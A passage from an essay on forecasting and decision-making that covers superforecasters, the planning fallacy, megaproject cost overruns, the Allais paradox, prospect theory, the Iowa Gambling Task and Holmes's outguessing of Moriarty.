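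The least time-consuming improvement was a tutorial on basic ideas about probability and judgement, which took about an hour to read and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year of the tournament. That gain is remarkable for so little reading, though it is small for any one forecast, equivalent to lowering a score from 0.20 to 0.18.

To test whether the forecasters' exact numbers mattered, Mellers also rounded their forecasts and scored them again. Ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even when she rounded to the nearest 20 percentage points, so they would have done about as well choosing from half a dozen phrases. Superforecasters lost accuracy when she rounded to the nearest five. Alexander admits that he has trouble believing this. If it is right, some people can tell a 62% chance from a 65% one, though that is still much less precise than Spock's predictions, which include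 a decimal place.

Most of the tournament's questions were about events within a year or so, and superforecasters have done badly on some longer-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers to humanity and some nearer-term developments in artificial intelligence. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score for that question is 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the specialists' is 0.84.

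The institute's 2025 report on the results shows that this was not just the occasional miss that anyone who makes enough forecasts will have. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the specialists about 25%. The past offered little guidance because progress was speeding up, and people who are good at starting from base rates will be slow to expect something that has never happened before. Still, because 2.3% is not zero, evidence 42 times more likely if the gold medal was coming than if it wasn't would have brought the superforecasters to about even odds.

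## Plans that work: fictional masterminds and the planning fallacy

Unlike a forecast of a single event, a plan works only if a series of events goes right. In the James Bond film *Skyfall* (2012), the villain Silva wants to kill M, the head of the British secret service, so he lets Bond capture him. The service locks him up in its underground headquarters, and its computer expert plugs Silva's laptop into the network, which opens the doors. Silva escapes into the London Underground, where accomplices hand him a police uniform. When Bond catches up, Silva sets off a bomb that brings a train down through the ceiling. He then goes to shoot M, who is giving evidence at an inquiry that day.

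Silva fails at the last step, but his plan should have failed much sooner. Bond might have shot him. The service might have held him somewhere else, or its expert might have examined the laptop on a computer that wasn't connected to the network. The inquiry might have met a day later.

The thieves in *Ocean's Eleven* (2001) also rely on other people's reactions. They tap a casino's telephone line, threaten its owner, and wait for him to call the police. Their men take the call, arrive dressed as an armed police team, and carry the money out in their kit bags. If the owner had had his own guards deal with the robbery, the money would have stayed in the vault.

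### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going right. The chance that all ten go right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%. To have a 90% chance of completing a twenty-step plan, a mastermind would need to be about 99.5% sure of every step.

The steps of a real plan are seldom independent. Perhaps the guards are sleepy on four nights out of five, and each step then works 98% of the time. On the fifth night somebody has warned them, and each step works only 58% of the time. Each step still works 90% of the time overall, but the ten-step plan now succeeds about 65% of the time, because the failures are concentrated on the nights when the guards have been warned. One step can also interfere with another. A fire alarm that draws the guards away from the vault may send them to the exit the thieves were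 going to use.

Adapting helps even more. If the thieves notice each failure in time and have a second method that works as often as the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time.

| Each step works 90% of the time at the first attempt | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no second method | 35% | 12% |
| Independent steps, second method works half the time | 60% | 36% |
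| Failures bunch together on bad nights, no second method | 65% | 53% |
| Independent steps, second method works 90% of the time | 90% | 82% |

A sensible robber would cut the number of steps and keep something in reserve. Fictional masterminds tend to do the opposite. When one seems to be improvising after a mishap, we often learn later that the mishap was part of the plan, so one more step had to go right.

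Films also spare the audience from judging a plan's odds. Fans at TV Tropes describe an "Unspoken Plan Guarantee," under which a plan will work if the characters keep it from the audience and go wrong if they explain it in advance. In *Ocean's Eleven*, we find out about the false police team only after it has left with the money. By then we are checking whether the plan makes sense and have no reason to ask how likely it was to work.

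People overrate long chains of events even when they know the odds of each step. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet required drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing each marble after drawing it. The other required drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the first bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the second had a 50% chance. The difference is small, but people focused on the 90% and did not allow enough for having to succeed seven times.

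### Why detail persuades

The chance that two things both happen can never exceed the chance of either one alone. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found signs of it even among professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47% on average, more than three times as high, although adding the invasion could only make the prediction less likely to come true.

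Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But people who judge a plan in real life usually see only one version too. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, and a reason makes an event easier to imagine.

A motive has the same effect in a murder story. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank what a police investigation might find. 23% of the students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police. The longer statement excludes killings with any other motive, so it should have seemed less likely. The researchers quote Pooh-Bah in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, who helps invent an execution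 and says the details were meant to give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

The best-known example of the fallacy is the Linda problem, in which 85% of students judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman then tried hard to get people to see the mistake. They showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the wrong one, that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. When 60 other students were asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

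### What "probable" means

Perhaps people answer a different question from the one the researchers think they have asked. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that listeners expect a speaker to give them relevant information. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the shorter statement must be at least as probable whatever she is like. So people sensibly take the word to mean something like "plausible" or "believable given what you have told me".

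To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Fifteen broke the rule. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical paraphrase.

This is a strong objection to treating every answer about Linda as an error, but some of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoid it. In one, which did not use the word "probable", they described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up in a run of 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one has appeared too, so the shorter is the better bet. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, apparently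 because its share of greens was closer to the die's.

Asking about numbers of people also avoids the word, and often reduces the error. In a question about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage did. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this approach on 1,032 Americans after publishing their plan for the study. They asked separate groups about one description each, and people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. The average answer was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". Some critics had suggested that people read the second phrase as covering everyone in either group, but changing it to "bank tellers and are feminists" made no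 real difference.

The same participants also read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The effect did not appear in his case, as the average estimate was 18 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists". James may have been a less convincing artist than Linda was a feminist. Participants thought that 36 in 100 people like James would be artists and that 58 in 100 people like Linda would be feminists.

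Error rates can also be much lower than 85%. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, had psychology students rate the chance of each statement about Linda from 0 to 100. In two experiments, 37% and 45% committed the fallacy. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, however, reports that the fallacy is robust across many groups and tasks, and that choosing more representative questions reduces overconfidence but does not seem to reduce the fallacy.

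Marshall and Meins also ran a game that is closer to a heist. A lone player wins by drawing a green chip from a bag in which a quarter of the chips are green. A team of two wins only if both players draw green, one from a bag like the lone player's and the other from a bag that is three-quarters green. The lone player has a 25% chance of winning and the team has 19%. In the two experiments, 60% and 55% of the students thought the team was more likely to win. The same mistake can make a robbery look more likely to succeed when a brilliant safe-cracker joins the gang, even if he only adds another step that must go right.

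### How long things take

People make more modest plans for their own work, and these go wrong too. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will go faster and better than similar projects have gone. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

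| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. But students who expected to take longer than the others generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

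A second experiment covered ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or mending a bicycle. Students were on average 74% sure that they would finish their academic tasks by the date they gave, but they finished 37% of them by then. Those with deadlines expected to finish a week early but typically finished two days early.

Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 3% concerned what might go wrong, and 1% concerned problems they had had before. Kahneman and Tversky had called this the inside view, in which the planner imagines the steps of this particular project and adds up the time they should take. With the outside view, the planner treats the project as one of a group and asks how long the others took. The inside view produces a scenario that can be convincing because each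 step leads naturally to the next, as in the scenarios shown to the forecasters in Istanbul.

Remembering past experience is not enough to correct optimistic predictions. In another experiment, students with a short computer assignment first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before it was due. Their predictions were as optimistic as those of students who had recalled nothing. The optimism disappeared only when students both recalled this and described how the current assignment could end up taking as long as earlier ones. On average, these students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days. Their individual predictions were still off by about two days, as much as everyone else's. The average was accurate because some students were now too pessimistic, which offset the errors of those who were still too optimistic.

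An essay on Read the Sequences recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken. It says the reply will sound "hideously long" and adds, "This answer is true." The advice is good, but the essay overstates how accurate the answer will be. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when the computer assignments would be done, and these outsiders said 8.5 days on average. The students doing the work predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the outsiders' average prediction was off by slightly more than their own.

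Another remedy is to plan backward from the finished task, much as a mystery novelist works back from the solution. In the experiments in *Backward planning*, people who did this predicted later finishing dates and paid more attention to possible delays.

### Opera houses and railways

When large projects miss their plans, they run late and over budget. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A reduced version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

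Such stories are memorable because they are extreme, so an average is more useful. In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, after allowing for inflation. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

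Flyvbjerg later collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. Solar power did best, with an average overrun of about 1%, while nuclear power stations averaged 120%. Building a solar farm may take thousands of steps, but most of them are installing another panel, and builders get very good at this with repetition.

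The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be lucky, because people start projects they would otherwise have avoided and then find ingenious ways to rescue them. This does happen, and a planner who can adapt has much better odds than one who can't. But *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand (2018)* counts overestimated benefits as part of the planning fallacy, along with underestimated costs and times, and Flyvbjerg's data show that benefits usually fall short of forecasts too. If ingenuity usually rescued projects, more of them should turn out better than promised.

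Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure. The planner picks a group of similar finished projects, finds out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises his own estimate accordingly. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg's team wrote for the British government in 2004, a railway planner had to add 40% to his estimate if he would accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% to cut that chance to one in five. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million, this gave £357 million and £400 million, both more than the £320 million the promoters had allowed for.

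The tests are encouraging but few. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared the method with standard ones on data from 56 real projects, and it gave the best forecasts of cost and time. It worked better when the past projects closely resembled the new one. The main difficulty is deciding which projects count as similar, since a planner who wants a low figure can choose past projects that produce one. Contractors who know the budget includes an extra 57% may also find ways to spend it. Tim Neerup Themsen found in 2019 that the method had produced an inaccurate estimate for a Danish programme to replace railway signals.

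### Mistakes or lies

Planners may also understate costs on purpose. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late? (2018)* gives Flyvbjerg's two explanations for low estimates. One is optimism, in which planners deceive themselves and, in the words of *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects (2013)*, "involuntarily spin scenarios of success". The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which they deceive whoever is paying, because projects compete for money and the one that looks cheapest tends to win. Both lead to the same low estimate, so we can't tell from the size of an overrun which was at work.

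The students' predictions show that people can be too optimistic without lying. Buehler and colleagues told some students in advance that their predictions would be checked for accuracy, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. But politicians have more reason to lie than students do, since a false forecast may get a railway built. Flyvbjerg thinks the lack of improvement in forecasts over 70 years points to lying, because people who make honest mistakes should eventually learn from them. The students, however, had also missed their own dates repeatedly without learning much, which weakens this argument.

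Overruns could arise even without optimism or lies. Suppose several towns each want a bridge that will cost £100 million, and honest engineers are as likely to estimate £80 million as £120 million. If the government funds only the bridges with the low estimates, every bridge it builds will go over budget. Other critics, including the engineering researcher Peter Love, blame changes to a project after its approval more than bad estimates. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project (2019)* replies that planners should have expected such changes, and that leaving them out is a form of underestimation.

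That report concerned a hydroelectric scheme in Canada whose cost had risen by billions of dollars. In 2020 the inquiry concluded that officials at the public energy company had concealed information that would have weakened the case for building it. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, was more open about the practice. When a new bus and rail station went hundreds of millions of dollars over budget, he wrote in a newspaper column that everyone had known the first estimate was far too low. He recommended starting to dig and making the hole so big that somebody would have to pay to fill it. Like Silva's plan, his depends on other people's reactions, but it has only about two steps.

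## Choosing under risk, with and without emotion

A planner who knows the odds of every option still has to choose one, and stories often give that choice to a character who feels nothing. In *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013), Captain Kirk, dying and frightened, asks Spock how to choose not to feel. Spock, in tears, says he doesn't know. Scientific American's *The Cognitive Science of Star Trek* traces Kirk's wish to an old philosophical hope that reason is separate from emotion and can overcome it.

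Economists have their own version of the man Kirk would like to be, an ideal reasoner who always maximises expected utility. He can be cautious, because a second million may add less to his life than the first did. For several decades economists treated this model as both a description of real people and a standard for them.

### Allais's two questions

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged the theory with two choices, first between A and B, then between C and D.

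| Option | Chance of 500 million francs | Chance of 100 million francs | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D, because 10% is nearly as good as 11% and the prize is five times as big. Each choice seems sensible, but no expected utility maximiser can make both. If he prefers A to B, then

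u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

If he prefers D to C, then

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100)

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever utilities we put in. A timid person can choose A and C, and a bold one can choose B and D, but nobody's utilities allow A and D. (Leonard Savage chose A and D himself when Allais put the questions to him, then decided that he had made a mistake.)

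In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C. Both combinations violate the theory. Professionals do much the same. For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers similar pairs of bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000, and 53% made the combination of choices that violates the theory.

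The Allais paradox is much less common when the prizes are small. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile and likely to appear when the prizes are huge and imaginary. They also describe a laboratory experiment with small prizes in which only 5% of students violated expected utility theory in either direction when the money was imaginary, and 8% when it was real.

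Allais also found that people change their minds when all the chances shrink in proportion. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered one group a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 78% chose the $30. They offered another group a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The second pair's chances are a quarter of the first pair's, so an expected utility maximiser would choose the same prize both times.

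A third group played a two-stage game. They had a 75% chance of being eliminated in the first stage, and if they survived they would get either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Overall, they had a 25% chance of winning $30 or a 20% chance of winning $45, the same as the second group. Yet 74% chose the $30, which seemed certain to them even though they would probably be eliminated before they could win it.

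Random slips could produce some of this pattern. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, and people slip more often when that difference is small. Under the choice formula that psychologists use to model how we interpret each other, if 78% of people choose the $30 in the first pair, about 58% should choose it in the second. The observed 42% is too low for slips alone to explain, but many experiments have found smaller changes.

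*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) counts an experiment against expected utility theory only if the majority switches sides. Of the 143 experimental designs reviewed in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025), 41% showed Allais's effect by this test and 7% showed the reverse. In a 2024 study by Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, which covered a wider range of prizes and odds, each figure was only 10%. People do violate the theory in the way Allais described, but mostly on questions similar to his.

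### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, and revised it in 1992. It replaces both the utilities and the probabilities in the expected utility formula.

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. Somebody with $50,000 who loses $100 thinks of having lost $100, and doesn't compare a life on $50,000 with a life on $49,900. The value v of gaining or losing x dollars is

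v = x^0.88 for a gain

v = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. These numbers are medians for the 25 graduate students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment.

People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

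w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The students' median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 77% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

Suppose someone offers you a coin toss that wins you $150 or loses you $100. On average you would gain $25. According to prospect theory, winning has a value of 150^0.88, or 82.2, and losing has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5. Multiplying by the weights for a 50% chance gives

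0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2

Refusing has a value of zero, so you refuse. The formula predicts that you would want a prize of $274 before risking $100. The students in the experiment typically wanted $202, so the formula overestimates their caution here.

Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why people refuse small, favourable bets. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, however rich he was, would also have to refuse a coin toss to win any sum at all or lose $1,000. Few people are that timid, so those who refuse small bets probably think about the possible loss by itself instead of about their total wealth.

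The weights explain why people are sometimes cautious and sometimes reckless. The students' median valuations were:

| | Winning $100 | Losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | As good as a certain $14 | As bad as losing $8 for certain |
| 95% chance | As good as a certain $78 | As bad as losing $84 for certain |

The average outcomes are $5 and $95. The students therefore overpaid for a long shot, like people who buy lottery tickets, and overpaid to avoid an unlikely loss, like people who buy insurance. They settled for too little when a gain was likely, and when a loss was likely, they preferred gambling to accepting a slightly smaller certain loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this combination.

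Prospect theory can also accommodate Allais's choices. Reducing the chance of a prize from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by nine percentage points, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers it by only about one. With these weights, anyone who values 500 million francs between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as 100 million will choose A and D. In expected utility theory both limits are 1.1 (if winning nothing has a value of zero), so no ratio allows both choices. But the students' value formula makes 500 million worth about 4.1 times as much as 100 million, which predicts a choice of B over A. That formula came from gambles over a few hundred dollars, so it may be a poor guide to how people value fortunes.

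### Two descriptions of one disease

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes relative to a reference point, so describing the same outcomes differently can change their choices. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between letting 400 people die for certain and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die.

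| How the options were described | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

The certain options are identical, and so are the gambles. But people who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. As with money, people were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses. A 2014 project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at about half the original size.

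Framing can lead people to choose a combination of options they would reject if they saw the combined outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150 people, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair.

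Everybody prefers an extra $10, so this is a mistake whatever a person's taste for risk. A calculating character would do better than most people here because he would add the two decisions together.

### How well the theory has held up

In 2020 an international team repeated 17 of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The combined results matched those from 1979 on 94% of the questions, although most effects were smaller. The weakest effect was the switch from caution about gains to risk-taking about losses, which did not appear in several comparisons.

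The team also reported that prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of choices, and expected utility theory for only 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory because that theory rules out fewer answers. Two questions with two options each allow four combinations of answers, of which expected utility theory typically permits two and prospect theory three. Random answers would therefore fit expected utility theory about 50% of the time and prospect theory about 75%. People's actual choices fitted prospect theory more often than random answers would, and expected utility theory slightly less often.

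Researchers disagree more about loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses counted 1.955 times as much as gains on average. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two smaller reviews, which found 1.31 across 17 studies of gambles and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the method, across 33 studies of how shoppers choose brands. If we ignore the other parts of prospect theory, a person who weighs losses 1.31 times as much as gains would accept the coin toss for $150 against $100, while a person who weighs them 1.955 times as much would refuse it.

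Loss aversion may also depend on which amounts people have just seen. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed that people seemed loss-averse when an experiment offered larger gains than losses, as many experiments do. The effect disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range, and reversed when the losses were larger. A $20 loss may seem big if it is the largest on offer and small if others reach $40. In 2018 David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses have no general tendency to matter more than gains, and that some supposed examples only show that people dislike change. However, Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design were strongly related to the size of its estimate. Most people probably are loss-averse in most experiments, but we should not assume that the figure of 2.25 holds for all people and situations.

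Allais's questions and the disease problem have another weakness as evidence. Researchers chose them because they expected people to break the theory, much as quiz-setters choose questions with surprising answers. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, avoided this by generating thousands of pairs of gambles and paying people according to one of their choices. The resulting collection, choices13k, contains 13,006 problems and more than a million decisions, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). (It is also the collection on which language models overestimated how closely people follow average payoffs.)

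Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 of the problems. For each theory, they used a neural network to find the curves that best fitted people's choices, then tested the theory on problems left out of the fitting.

| Theory | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Network with almost no restrictions | 84.8% |

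Prospect theory beat expected utility theory by less than one percentage point. Few randomly generated problems resemble Allais's, so a theory can get that kind wrong and still predict most choices. The network's estimates also showed much less overweighting of small probabilities than earlier experiments had. But the comparison gives expected utility theory an advantage, because the researchers gave it a major feature of prospect theory by applying its utility curve to gains and losses instead of total wealth.

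The larger improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative. Both classic theories value each gamble separately, but people seem to treat the same prize or risk differently when the alternative changes. The mixture of theories uses two value curves, only one of which is loss-averse, and two weighting curves, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged. It blends them differently for each problem, depending mostly on the best and worst outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) provides similar evidence. A computer search for simple formulas in these data rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but the best formula it found compares each gamble's advantages over the other.

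### Patients who feel less

Fear of losing and the comfort of certainty are obvious explanations for many of these choices, so we might expect people to choose better without emotion. The closest we can come to testing this is to study people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, because the damage often blunts their feelings without lowering their intelligence.

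The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one such patient, whom he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. He still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. In the laboratory he could think of many ways to handle a social problem and foresee where each would lead, but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

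In expected utility terms, Elliot could estimate the probabilities, but no outcome seemed much better to him than another. This is close to what Galef predicted for a person without emotion. But Elliot is only one case, and he had lost brain tissue as well as feelings, so we can't be sure that the lack of feeling caused his troubles.

Damasio's colleagues at the University of Iowa, led by Antoine Bechara, designed a card game to measure the problem. In the Iowa Gambling Task, which they published in 1994, a player starts with $2,000 of play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ.

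| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

In 1997 the Iowa group repeated the game with ten healthy players and six patients, measured how much their palms sweated, and stopped them now and then to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat before taking a card from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. Three of the ten chose well without ever working it out. None of the patients sweated before taking a card, and the three who worked out what was wrong with the decks still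 chose badly. Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that the body learns to react to an option that has turned out badly before, and that this reaction steers us away from it even before we can explain why.

Later experiments have weakened this argument against Kirk's wish. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland pointed out that the Iowa group had asked broad questions, such as what the players knew about the game. A player could have a good idea of which decks were better and not think to mention it. When Maia and McClelland asked about each deck, they found that players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and knew it much earlier than the 1997 study had claimed. Feelings may still have helped these players, but the game does not show that feelings came before knowledge.

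Another possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they had trouble unlearning a preference. Decks A and B look better at first because they pay more and their large losses come later, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people, which supports this explanation.

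The sweating is ambiguous too, since players might sweat before choosing from deck A or B because those cards can bring much larger losses. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Healthy players also choose less sensibly than the original results suggested. In 2013 Helen Steingroever and colleagues reviewed data from several groups and found that many healthy people like deck B, which loses money overall but rarely produces a loss.

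### What a feeling is about

The strongest evidence that emotion can hurt decisions comes partly from the same laboratory. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, gave people $20 and 20 rounds of a game. In each round, a player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss, either losing it or getting back $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so a player who bet every round could expect to finish with $25, and had only a 13% chance of finishing with less than the $20 he would have kept by never betting.

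Healthy players bet their dollar in 58% of the rounds and became more reluctant to bet after a loss. Fifteen patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion, including the ventromedial cortex, bet theirs in 84% of the rounds and finished with more money. The patient group was small, and their injuries varied.

The two games reward different responses to a loss. Each coin toss is independent, so losing a dollar on one toss is no reason to avoid the next. But a player who loses $1,250 on deck B has learned something about the deck, and it would be a mistake to ignore her resulting wariness just because it is a feeling.

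People also learn what they want from their emotions. A person choosing between two jobs may be disappointed by an offer and realize that she wanted the other job. Her disappointment gives her information about her utilities, which she needs before she can apply the formula. But if she is gloomy because she slept badly, and turns down both jobs, her mood has nothing to do with either of them.

Damasio describes another patient with ventromedial damage, who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he stayed calm, steered gently and arrived safely. The next day Damasio offered him a choice of two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man said that was fine. A healthy person would have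 been bored long before then, which would have been a good reason to stop.

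## Outguessing an opponent: Holmes, Moriarty and real players

When the danger comes from someone who is trying to guess what you will do, the odds can depend on what you are thinking, unlike the odds in a coin toss.

The best-known example in fiction is the train chase in Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem". Professor Moriarty, who runs most of London's crime, has promised to destroy Sherlock Holmes. Holmes and Watson board an express at Victoria Station to catch a boat to the Continent, and Moriarty runs onto the platform just too late to stop them. Watson thinks they have shaken him off. Holmes replies that Moriarty is his intellectual equal and will do what Holmes himself would do, which is to hire a special train and catch them while they wait for the boat. So they get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and hide behind a pile of luggage as the special train passes. Holmes remarks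 that it would have been a master stroke had Moriarty "deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly".

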